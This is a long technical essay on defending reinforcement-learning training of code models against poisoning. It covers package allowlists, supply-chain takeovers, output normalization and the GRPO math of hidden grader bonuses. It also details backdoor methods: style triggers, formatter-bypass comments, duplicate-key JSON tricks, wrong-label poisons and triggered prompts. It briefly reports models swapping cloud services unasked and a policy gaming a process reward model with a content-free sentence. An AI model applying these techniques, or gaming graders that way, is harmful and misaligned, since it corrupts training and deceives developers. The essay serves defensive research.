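Models sometimes name packages that nobody has published. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for someone to install it, a technique called slopsquatting. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) measured the problem in 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented, with 205,474 different invented names in total.

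Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and checked the package names against the live registries. Each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of its package references. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, was 4.8%. Earlier versions of the study reported rates about a quarter higher, largely because they counted correct imports such as `PIL` as invented packages.

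Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters. Adding retrieved information about real packages to the prompt reduced the rate to 11.5%. All these studies prompted already trained models that nobody had deliberately poisoned, so they measure ordinary mistakes.

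Attackers have so far registered few of the invented names. Churilov found that real packages appeared under 25 of 2,282 names within about six months. At least one of these packages was malicious, and some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. But all five models invented the same 104 names, so a single registration could reach users of several models. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware.

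An allowlist that includes every package on PyPI would let suspicious packages through. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for suspicious package names and found that half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was `pil`, which a model could easily confuse with the module that Pillow provides. An allowlist limited to reviewed packages would exclude it.

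*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) enforces an allowlist of package names while the model is writing. When the model begins a `pip install` command, it blocks every token that could not lead to a listed name. This reduced the rate of invented packages to zero for five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters and made responses take 7% to 28% longer. The models' scores on the programming benchmark HumanEval did not change, but its problems rarely require installing anything, so this doesn't show whether the restriction makes package-dependent tasks harder.

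The guarantee covers only `pip install` commands, so a model can still put an unlisted package in a requirements file. Blocking can also steer the model to the wrong package. Liu and colleagues describe a model that tries to install `google-protobuf` when the real package is `protobuf`. Once it has written `google-`, it can only finish with a listed name that starts with that prefix.

Blocking unlisted package names during training may also leave the model preferring those packages when the block is absent, because the reward never penalizes a name the model cannot write. Withholding the reward from solutions with unlisted imports would teach the model to avoid them, as long as it sometimes produces a permitted solution.

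### Two listed libraries for one purpose

Suppose a list permits both `requests` and `httpx`, another Python library for downloading data. The model writes eight correct solutions, four with each library. All eight pass, so every advantage is zero. Now suppose an attacker has damaged the environment's copy of `httpx` so that it fails when called. The four `requests` solutions pass and get an advantage of +1, while the four `httpx` solutions fail and get −1. Training moves the model toward `requests`, and the list doesn't prevent this because it permits both libraries.

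If the attacker does this only in tasks that contain a trigger, the preference can become a backdoor. Pinning both libraries by hash would stop this sabotage, but an attacker who controls the tests could still favor one of them. The developer can remove the choice only by allowing just one library for each purpose.

That is harder than deleting one name, because Python's standard library includes `urllib`, which can also download data, and the data-analysis library pandas can read a table directly from a web address. A strict rule has to block downloads through both while allowing pandas for other work, which a list of package names can't express. The model also chooses whether to use a library at all. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) treats this choice as separate from choosing a package and version, and from deciding whether to reuse something the project already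 has.

A planted preference for a library could be hard to notice because models already strongly favor some libraries. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 tasks from BigCodeBench and asked them to use an external library without naming one. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks. The numerical library NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it.

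The preferences were even stronger when Twist and colleagues asked for the first code of a new project. Every model used Requests and BeautifulSoup in all 100 of its programs for collecting data from websites. For a web server, 88% of the responses used Flask and 9% used FastAPI, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may use different libraries. The tested models' recommendations poorly predicted which libraries they used, so a developer looking for a planted preference should examine generated code instead of asking the model.

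Existing projects seem to produce more variety. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests from five coding agents and found 3,988 different external libraries. The agents may still have preferences, because an agent working on an existing project often has to follow choices that its developers have already made. Models may not always follow those choices, however. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites a study in which models sometimes replaced the cloud services in existing code without being asked.

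### When a trusted package turns malicious

An allowlist of package names does not protect against an attacker who takes over a listed package, as happened with LiteLLM in March 2026. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically.

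Hash pinning would have protected anyone who had pinned an earlier version, because the malicious releases were different files. But a developer who created or updated the list during those hours could have recorded the malicious file's hash. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore recent releases. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious releases for the whole attack, though it can also delay urgent security fixes. Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the malicious code, which was only in the packages on PyPI.

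Later that month an attacker took over axios, a JavaScript library for web requests with more than 100 million weekly downloads. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, relays the maintainer's account of being deceived with a fake Slack workspace and a video meeting. According to Datadog Security Labs, the attacker published two malicious releases that stayed available for about three hours. Each required an additional package, `plain-crypto-js`, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine that installed it. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group.

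Existing hash pins would also have blocked these releases. A private registry that permitted any version of axios would have blocked them if it applied its allowlist to transitive dependencies, because `plain-crypto-js`, an imitation of the popular `crypto-js`, was a new package and would not have been on the list. A check of the program's own imports would have found only axios.

Records of where a package came from can't replace a hash. In August 2026, attackers compromised the GitHub account behind keyv, another popular JavaScript package, and published malicious updates through the project's normal release process. The updates therefore carried valid proof of origin, as eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* explains.

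In a training environment, the developer has to create the list of hashes. If the environment's supplier provides both the packages and the hashes, a malicious package will match its listed hash.

### A much shorter list in mathematics

Formal mathematics uses a similar defense. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier results or from axioms, which it accepts without proof. Anyone can declare a new axiom, so a model could "prove" a theorem by declaring it an axiom. It could also write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, which Lean accepts with a warning and records as an axiom.

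To prevent this, a verifier can have Lean list every axiom that a proof depends on and reject the proof if any is not permitted. The three axioms usually permitted are `propext`, which treats logically equivalent statements as equal, `Quot.sound`, which treats objects as equal once they are proven to be in the same class, and `Classical.choice`, which lets a proof select an object from any collection known not to be empty. Almost all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, uses no others, so the restriction is rarely a problem. It does exclude proofs that speed up long calculations by relying on Lean's compiler, since these add an axiom.

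The allowlist still lets a model choose among different proof techniques, prove unnecessary intermediate results, and write anything in names and comments. Lean files can also run ordinary code during compilation, so the verifier needs a sandbox even if it permits only the three axioms.

The theorem statement may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that the kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement expresses the intended problem. They cite an audit of five benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. An attacker who writes the statement could include contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable without a forbidden axiom.

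### What a list costs

Software needs a far longer list. Of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks, 813 have reference solutions that use external libraries, so permitting only Python's standard library would rule out 71% of the reference solutions. The real loss would be smaller, because some of these tasks can be solved without external libraries and because BigCodeBench deliberately tests library use. A moderately long list would avoid much of the loss, since the reference solutions for the 525 tasks that Twist and colleagues selected use only 34 libraries.

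Real projects need a wider variety of libraries. In Twist and Zhang's data, 21.8% of the agents' pull requests added an import from an external library. The share ranged from 3.2% for Go to 38.1% for TypeScript and JavaScript. These figures leave out changes that used a library the file had already imported, so they understate how much of the work depends on external code. A single allowlist for all of these projects would have needed thousands of entries.

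Separate lists for each project are much easier to manage. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency, so limiting agents to the dependencies a project already lists would seldom have interfered with their work. A few of the pull requests that did add dependencies created new projects and added many packages at once. Agents may avoid adding dependencies because they struggle to install them, so better agents might need exceptions more often. A developer that buys an environment would have to review the starting list, since the supplier wrote it.

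Software can handle long allowlists quickly. Liu and colleagues' program took 21 seconds to prepare a list of three million names and a quarter of a second to load it. Reviewing packages takes much more work, with 700 to 800 new projects appearing on PyPI every day. The developer must also replace pinned versions when someone discovers a security flaw, and review the new files before recording their hashes. In Twist and Zhang's data, three-quarters of the dependencies that agents added specified a version, but these included loose requirements such as "below 2.0", which still let the installer choose among many releases.

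A fixed list can also teach the model outdated habits. A model trained for months on one version of a library learns that version's functions, which later versions may remove or rename. If training rewards only listed packages, the model may also avoid a better unlisted one after deployment, even where the user would allow it. The developer could reduce these effects by varying the approved versions and libraries between environments, but this would restore some of the choices the list was meant to remove.

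## What does normalizing outputs before grading remove?

An allowlist limits which libraries a program can use, but the model can still choose quote marks, loops and variable names. Normalization keeps these choices from affecting the reward. Before grading, developer-controlled software rewrites each output toward its canonical form, much as answer normalizers in mathematics replace several fraction commands with one. Outputs that normalize to the same text are identical when they reach the grader, so even a grader written by an attacker can't reward one more than another.

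Normalization removes only the difference in reward, because training still acts on the original text.

### Why style earns no credit

Let *N* be the normalizer and *c* = *N*(*y*) the normal form of an output *y*. The policy's probability of writing *y* in response to a prompt *x* is then a product of two factors:

*π*(*y* | *x*) = *π*(*c* | *x*) × *π*(*y* | *c*, *x*)

*π*(*c* | *x*) is the probability of writing any output whose normal form is *c*. *π*(*y* | *c*, *x*) is the probability of choosing the particular version *y* among those outputs, such as the one with single quotes.

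Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. If the reward *R* depends only on *c*, that direction is the average, over the policy's outputs, of

*R*(*c*) ∇ log *π*(*y* | *x*) = *R*(*c*) ∇ log *π*(*c* | *x*) + *R*(*c*) ∇ log *π*(*y* | *c*, *x*)

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that increases the quantity after it fastest. The last term is the one that acts on style. Averaging it over all versions of one normal form, and using the identity *p* ∇ log *p* = ∇*p*, gives

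*R*(*c*) Σ *π*(*y* | *c*, *x*) ∇ log *π*(*y* | *c*, *x*) = *R*(*c*) ∇ Σ *π*(*y* | *c*, *x*) = *R*(*c*) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the versions always add up to 1, so no change in the parameters can raise their sum. Training on an output with single quotes makes the model more likely to use single quotes, but training on outputs with double quotes has the opposite effect, and the two cancel on average.

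The pushes also cancel on average under GRPO, provided that every reward in the group depends only on normal forms.

### A hidden bonus for quote marks

Suppose an attacker's grader secretly adds 0.1 to the reward of any passing program that uses single quotes. Four programs pass, two of them with single quotes, so the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes single quotes more likely, although all four programs are correct.

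Now a formatter converts every program to double quotes before the grader runs. All four programs earn 1, and every advantage is zero. If the formatter used single quotes instead, all four would earn 1.1 and the advantages would still be zero, so either standard works.

Without the formatter, reducing the bonus to 0.001 would hardly weaken the attack, because GRPO divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation, which scales small differences back up. The same happens with PRepair's small penalty for large edits. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this effect for groups whose answers all agree. It holds only if the bonus is much larger than the tiny constant that the training code adds to the standard deviation. In an example from *CONCUR* (2026), all eight outputs are correct, but one has a slightly lower secondary score. That output's standardized score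 is −2.47 however small the difference.

A bonus has much less influence when some outputs fail. If the rewards are 1.1, 1, 0 and 0, the two passing programs have advantages of 1.09 and 0.90, a gap of 0.19 instead of 2. An attacker would therefore do best with tasks that the model nearly always solves.

Developers can also leave out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that this preserves the true scale of reward differences, and Gupta and Joshi list Dr. GRPO as a GRPO variant that does this. The advantages in the example would then be ±0.05, which weakens the bonus but doesn't remove it as the formatter does.

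The formatter only defends against bonuses for choices it rewrites. If the attacker moves the bonus from single quotes to while loops, which ordinary formatters don't change, the advantages return to ±1.

### How a style can still spread

The derivation compares versions of the same normal form, so it doesn't cover a style that appears more often in correct programs than in wrong ones, like the while loops in the earlier example.

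An attacker could create such a correlation without changing the grader. For example, the starting files might include a useful worked example written with single quotes, so that models that copy it tend to both answer correctly and use single quotes. Guo and colleagues' poisoned prompts relied on a similar correlation, which normalizing the answer would not have removed.

Habits that the model already has may survive too. Developers often add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model *π*₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

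*π*\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*R*(*y* | *x*) / *β*)

Here *β* is the strength of the penalty. If two versions earn equal rewards, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. So if poisoned demonstrations taught the starting model to prefer one style nine to one, the ideal policy keeps that ratio.

Actual training can move away from this ideal. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a simplified model with a separate parameter for every output. It finds that a penalty weak enough to allow large improvements has a strong corrective effect only after the policy's coverage of the best outputs has fallen exponentially.

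The parameters that determine correctness also affect style. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that assigns one adjustable score to each possible output. If two outputs have probabilities *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ and advantages *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ, then

d/d*t* log(*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

When both advantages equal the same positive number *a*, the right-hand side is *a*(*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ), so the more common output becomes even more common relative to the other. For example, a policy might write a correct program with single quotes 30% of the time, the same program with double quotes 20% of the time, and a wrong program otherwise. Once its failure rate has dropped to 1%, the equation gives about 82% for single quotes and 17% for double quotes. Among correct programs, the share with single quotes has risen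 from 60% to 83%, although both versions earn the same reward.

Language models share parameters in far more complicated ways, so the equation can't predict how strong this effect would be in practice. But it fits the earlier experiment in which a small model settled on one docstring style during ordinary training. For an attacker, the effect means that a style only has to be somewhat more common than the alternatives at the start.

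Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the frequency of that outcome within the group. In theory, this makes outcomes with equal rewards equally common, which would undo even a nine-to-one preference. To use this as a defense, a developer would have to treat single and double quotes as separate outcomes, which requires knowing in advance which choice to protect. The attacker's style would still appear half the time.

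Chance can also shift the model's style. Suppose a group contains four programs with each kind of quote mark, and luck alone determines which four of the eight pass. The two styles have equal numbers of passing programs in only 51% of such groups, and in the rest the update favors one style. These effects cancel over many groups, but a finite training run can leave a net shift, though an attacker can't choose its direction. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation makes this noise worse on prompts where rewards vary little.

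Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that clipping, which limits how much a single update can change an output's probability, amplifies what the model already tends to do. Other researchers attribute the gains to test problems in the training data, or argue that clipping is too weak to explain them. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a style will stay the same just because the reward doesn't depend on it.

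Some versions of GRPO also divide an output's contribution by the length of its raw text. If two passing outputs have the same normal form but one has 100 tokens and the other 130, each token of the shorter one gets 30% more weight in the update. Dr. GRPO drops this division too.

A developer who wants to enforce one style, and not just stop rewarding differences in style, can require the normal form by withholding the reward whenever the formatter would change the program. Like other format rules, this rejects some correct programs, even over a single misplaced space.

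### Imposing one style on training code

The best experimental evidence on style rules comes from supervised code classifiers. Ye and colleagues poisoned the training data of CodeBERT, a small model for analyzing code, with one of their style triggers. They rewrote the examples to follow various style rules before training. The table shows the attack success rate with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples poisoned, and the model's ordinary accuracy when 5% were poisoned.

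| Style rule | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | Accuracy at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 86.3% | 89.1% | 93.7% | 62.1% |
| Imposes a different style of the trigger's type | 5.2% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 63.5% |
| Imposes a style of another type | 86.2% | 89.0% | 93.6% | 62.0% |
| Imposes the trigger's own style | 96.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 61.8% |

If the trigger were a while loop, for instance, a rule that turned every loop into a for loop would remove it, but a rule about how to increment a variable would not. The developer therefore needs a rule that covers the type of coding choice the trigger uses, but doesn't have to recognize the trigger.

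The last row shows the risk of choosing a standard at random, but the result is also puzzling. If every training example had the trigger's style, the style would no longer distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones, so the backdoor should have been harder to learn. Ye and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger number of triggers, but that doesn't resolve the puzzle.

In RLVR, normalizing before grading can't backfire in this way, because adding the same bonus to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. It could still backfire if the developer later does supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten programs, because the model would then imitate whichever style the rule imposed.

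An attacker can also combine two styles into one trigger. Ye and colleagues trained a classifier on such a trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, and the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time when both styles were present in testing. Removing one style barely changed the success rate (81.1%), while removing the other cut it to 21.4%. A normalization rule that removes only one of the styles may therefore not weaken the attack.

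### Language models as normalizers

Writing a rule for every kind of equivalent code would take a lot of work, so a developer might instead ask a language model to rewrite programs in a standard style. Ye and colleagues tested ten models on 100 poisoned programs for each type of attack and counted how often the rewrite disrupted the trigger. For comparison, they included inserted triggers, such as odd variable names or code that doesn't affect the result.

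| Language model | Style triggers disrupted | Inserted triggers disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.7% | 94–96% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 99–100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.0% | 93–97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 66.5% | 99–100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.2% | 99–100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.2% | 99–100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 63.0% | 93–99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.2% | 99–100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 49.5% | 78–98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.2% | 93–100% |

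The ranges cover three kinds of inserted trigger. Ye and colleagues call Qwen2.5 14B the most effective normalizer, but its rate for style triggers is the lowest of the ten models. Larger models weren't consistently better, as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 72-billion-parameter one. All ten models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The average removal rate for style triggers was 63.5%, and GRPO can still learn from the triggers that remain. In the example with four passing programs, suppose the normalizer erases the rewarded style from each program independently with that probability and never introduces it. At least one of the two styled programs then keeps its bonus in 60% of groups. Across all groups, the styled programs have an average advantage of about 0.40, compared with 1 without normalization, so the habit still spreads, but more slowly.

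A language model has other drawbacks as a normalizer. It may rewrite two equivalent programs differently, leaving them without a common normal form. It may also fix a bug while tidying the code, and the policy would earn a reward for a program that doesn't work. Comments in the program could contain instructions addressed to the normalizer. A conventional formatter avoids these problems, but it normalizes fewer choices.

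Another approach is to look for the trigger and replace only that. *CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) hides each variable name and statement in a program in turn and measures how much a classifier's confidence changes. Hiding the trigger in a poisoned program tends to change the confidence far more than hiding anything else, whereas in a clean program many parts each have a small effect. If the changes are concentrated in one place, a second model replaces the code there with ordinary code.

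This defense changes less of the program than full normalization, and it reduced attack success rates by at least 40%, 40% and 12% more than earlier defenses on three tasks. But it protects an already poisoned model by cleaning its inputs, and it looks for triggers in single names or statements, so a style spread across a whole program would be harder to isolate.

### Rephrasing text for a learned grader

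Style has more influence when the grader is a model. A process reward model, for example, scores each step of a solution instead of checking only the final answer. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a process reward model's scores as the only reward. They then rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again.

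On problems held out from training, the average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. Rephrasing the outputs lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395 points) depended on wording.

Simpler tests would not have predicted this. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions, the scores of two larger process reward models changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Neither model was the grader used in the training run, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, GRPO may train a policy to use wording that ordinary solutions rarely contain. A developer should therefore test a grader on the trained policy's outputs, not only on a fixed set of solutions.

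Rephrasing removed less than half of the gain, and little of the rest came from better mathematics. Accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%, so the grader was also rewarding something in the content of wrong solutions. With another process reward model, the policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which earned a perfect score without solving anything. No normalizer can fix this, because any faithful rephrasing of that sentence would also contain no solution.

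Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions only after training. If a developer rephrased every output during training, the policy would no longer be rewarded for wording that rephrasing removes, but it could still discover patterns that survive rephrasing.

Language models that judge code have similar weaknesses. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) finds that longer variable names and comments praising the code raise the scores these models give, even when the program behaves the same. A normalizer that renamed variables and deleted comments would hide both from the judge. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), researchers had one language model rewrite other models' responses in a common style before the responses were judged. A measure of how much Llama-3.1-8B favored its own responses fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, so some of the preference remained.

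### What formatters leave behind

Research on code authorship gives an idea of how much style survives normalization. If a classifier can still identify a program's author after normalization, the normalized text contains stylistic choices that an attacker's grader could reward.

Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, collected C programs by 30 people who had all solved the same eight competition problems. They deleted the comments and standardized the layout with the formatter clang-format. Two existing attribution methods still identified the right author for 68.8% and 75.4% of the programs, compared with about 3% for random guessing. Both methods had scored about 98% in their original studies, so removing comments and layout differences may have lowered their accuracy. The researchers think the switch from C++ to C,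 which offers fewer ways to write the same thing, also contributed to the drop.

They then wrote 13 stronger normalization rules, which replaced variable and function names, reduced the variety of data types and simplified control structures. The two methods' accuracy dropped to 20.4% and 14.6%. Accuracy recovered to 53.3% and 52.9% when the researchers added normalized programs to the training data, but those figures were measured on a mixture of original and normalized programs. If accuracy on the originals stayed the same, accuracy on the normalized programs was about 38% and 30%, still roughly ten times the rate for guessing.

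The recovery matters for security because an attacker can adapt too. An attacker who knows which formatter a developer uses can run it on sample programs and choose a feature that survives formatting.

Horlboge and colleagues also prove that no program can remove every trace of authorship in all cases. A perfect normalizer would turn two programs into the same text exactly when they behave alike, so comparing its outputs would show whether any two programs are equivalent, which is impossible to decide in general. Their example is a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly takes remainders in a while loop, another subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and a third calls itself, and a formatter would leave all three distinct.

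Language models also have recognizable coding habits. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 programs by 20 models and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each one. Their best classifier distinguished five GPT models with 95.8% accuracy. After a tool systematically shortened the names in the code, a classifier of the same design was 90.0% accurate. With all 20 models, accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%.

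These models were writing larger programs, such as a link-shortening service, and could design them differently. The classifiers therefore probably relied partly on differences in how the programs worked, which a normalizer is supposed to preserve. Tihanyi and colleagues found that the flow of data between variables was especially useful for telling the models apart. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) notes that reformatting makes attribution less reliable, but a developer can't assume that it removes every sign of which model wrote the code.

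### Attacks on the normalizer

Normalization protects the reward only if the attacker's software can never read the original text. This is difficult to ensure when the agent works inside a container the attacker supplied. A program there could read files as the agent writes them and record their style in a data file for the tests to read later. The developer should copy the finished source files out, normalize them elsewhere and run the tests in a fresh container that holds only the normalized versions.

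The formatter's settings need protection too. Many formatters read a settings file from the project, and an attacker who supplies the starting files could use it to turn off the rule for quote marks. Special comments can also make a formatter skip part of a file. For example, the Python formatter Black skips code that follows the comment `# fmt: off`. The developer should use fixed settings and delete such comments before formatting.

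A formatter is also a software package, so an attacker could take it over as others took over LiteLLM. In a similar attack in July 2025, someone published malicious versions of eslint-config-prettier, a JavaScript package that helps a code checker work alongside the formatter Prettier. According to the public vulnerability record, CVE-2025-54313, installing one of them launched malware on Windows.

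A compromised formatter could do more damage than a single poisoned environment, because the developer may run it on every task's outputs. For example, it could insert an error into any program that contains a for loop, so that programs with while loops passed more often. This would create the correlation that the formatter was supposed to remove. Pinning the formatter's hash would keep out a tampered update, and running it without network access would limit what it could steal. The developer could also use a separate parser to check that formatting doesn't change any program's structure.

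Even a normalizer that no one has tampered with can hide a bad answer from the grader if it parses the text differently from the software that later uses it. Suppose a model has to name a library in JSON and writes `{"library": "requests", "library": "quickprices"}`. A normalizer that keeps the first duplicate entry passes `requests` to the grader, which approves it. Python's standard JSON reader keeps the last entry, so if the developer later feeds the model's raw output to an installer that uses this reader, the installer will install `quickprices`.

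Line breaks can cause the same problem. In JavaScript, a function that has `return` on one line and a value on the next returns nothing, because the line break ends the statement. A normalizer that joined the two lines would turn a broken function into a working one, and the model would earn a reward for code that fails in use.

Even closely related tools can disagree often, as the two Math-Verify settings did in Xin's audit. A developer can avoid many of these problems by using the normalized text everywhere, so that the tests run the same program the user receives. Ambiguous outputs, such as JSON with duplicate entries, should earn no reward. If the normalizer repaired them instead, training would not discourage the model from producing them.

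## Which poisons survive all of these constraints?

Every defense described so far leaves the model some choices. Attackers can also exploit free choices in encryption software, so cryptographers have studied what happens when none remain. Their results suggest what removing all of the model's choices could achieve and which attacks it would still miss.

### When only one output is valid

Encryption software turns a message into a ciphertext, which only someone with the key can read. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) considers an attacker who secretly replaces this software with a version that leaks the user's key through the ciphertexts, which the attacker intercepts. The ciphertexts must still decrypt to the right messages, or users would notice.

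The attack works because most encryption software uses a random number when it encrypts a message. Suppose there are 128 possible random numbers, so each message has 128 valid ciphertexts. The attacker builds a secret rule into the software that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every ciphertext. Each message leaks one bit of the key. To leak a 0, the software picks one of the roughly 64 ciphertexts that the rule marks 0. After 128 messages, the attacker has a complete 128-bit key. The ciphertexts look random to anyone without the secret rule, even someone who knows the key.

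Bellare and colleagues show that an encryption scheme resists such attacks if it has unique ciphertexts:

|{ *C* : *D*(*K*, *C*, *A*, *τ*) = *M* }| ≤ 1

For a given key, unencrypted data sent with the message, and receiver's record of earlier messages, at most one ciphertext decrypts to a given message. Modified software that has to produce a valid ciphertext must therefore produce the same one as unmodified software, so the attacker learns nothing extra from the ciphertext.

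Even if the honest software gives the same output every time, the modified software can choose among other ciphertexts if the decryption program accepts them. Similarly, even if a model always writes one half as `1/2`, an attacker can still try to teach it to write `0.5` if the checker accepts that too.

*Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2017) proves that these attacks are equivalent to steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking communication. The paper also points out that software using 10 bits of randomness can reliably leak at most 10 bits per output. This supports counting a model's choices in bits, as with the 6.6 bits in the download function. But the limit applies to a single output, and an attacker can spread a message over many outputs.

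### One rare input defeats the guarantee

The proof assumes that the modified software produces valid ciphertexts for every input. Berndt and Liśkiewicz note that other cryptographers criticized the original result for depending on this assumption. An attacker could violate it for a single input, such as a secret 128-bit string. The software would encrypt all other messages correctly, but when it received that string, it would add the user's key to the ciphertext. A trillion random test messages would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of including the string. This attack works even against schemes with unique ciphertexts.

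Users can still catch the leak by checking every ciphertext as the software produces it. If only one ciphertext is valid, anyone with the key and the message can tell whether the software produced the right one. This check exposes the leak when the attacker uses the secret string, but it doesn't reveal the string in advance.

The argument about a single valid output also holds for a language model, because a poisoned model that passes a task with only one acceptable output writes exactly what an honest model would. However, this guarantee depends on conditions that training rarely meets. Few language tasks have only one correct output. In encryption, a standard determines the correct output, and the receiver decrypts the whole of every ciphertext. In training, the supplier of the environment may write the reference answer, most verifiers ignore the reasoning, and developers often stop verifying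 outputs when training ends.

Each of these gaps lets through a different kind of poison. Training also changes weights that the model uses for other tasks, so restricting its outputs on the training tasks doesn't restrict its behavior elsewhere.

### Poison in the required content

A wrong reference answer can already be in canonical form. If the correct answer is 19 and the attacker's key lists 91, a model that writes 91 in the required box satisfies the format, and normalization leaves the number unchanged. A poison also survives when a test requires a planted line of code, when a harmful edit changes one character, or when an attacker takes over a package on the allowlist.

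In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor using only wrong labels. They trained a small classifier to recognize handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The training data also included correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch.

When the researchers put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labeled 9.8% of them as 7. They then added 9,000 correctly labeled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 and trained again, and the share rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the classifier almost never made this mistake. The backdoor had spread to digits that the attacker never mislabeled. The classifier output only a digit, so there was no notation or wording to standardize.

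This was supervised training, in which the model is trained directly on the label. In RLVR, the model has to produce the wrong answer before the verifier can reward it. A group of eight outputs will rarely include a wrong answer that the model gives 0.1% of the time, but it has a 34% chance of including one that the model gives 5% of the time. A wrong key is therefore most effective when it matches a common mistake. If one of the eight outputs matches the key, that output gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others, including any correct ones, get −0.38.

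Multiple-choice formats can make this attack easier, because the model will often try the attacker's option by chance. The developer could have several models solve each problem and compare their answers with the key, but this is an added check that doesn't narrow the solution space.

Correct answers can still poison a model. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned models on requests to name a bird, using names from an 1838 book. The example answers were names that have since fallen out of use when the user was called Michael, and names still in use for other users. With 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, the open model Qwen3-8B adopted a 19th-century persona in 71.9% of its answers to unrelated questions that mentioned Michael. With the poisoned examples alone, the rate was at most 10%.

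Each training answer was the name of a bird, so a format rule would have accepted them all. An allowlist of current bird names would have excluded the poison, but a developer would have written one only if they already suspected the bird names. If the attacker supplied the canonical answers, the outdated name "Swallow-tailed Hawk" could be the only answer that earned a reward.

### Poison outside the constrained part

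Guo and colleagues' backdoor works even though the reference answers and the verifier are both correct. In their threat model, the attacker can add prompts and reference answers to the training data but can't change the verifier, the training code or the weights. The attacker also doesn't know which model the developer will train, so the researchers used other open models to select the 200 poisoned prompts.

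The attack worked on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science or programming. With the trigger present, the attack success rate was 60.5% to 76.3%, compared with 10.7% to 25.8% for models trained on clean data. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones. The same number of poisoned prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes.

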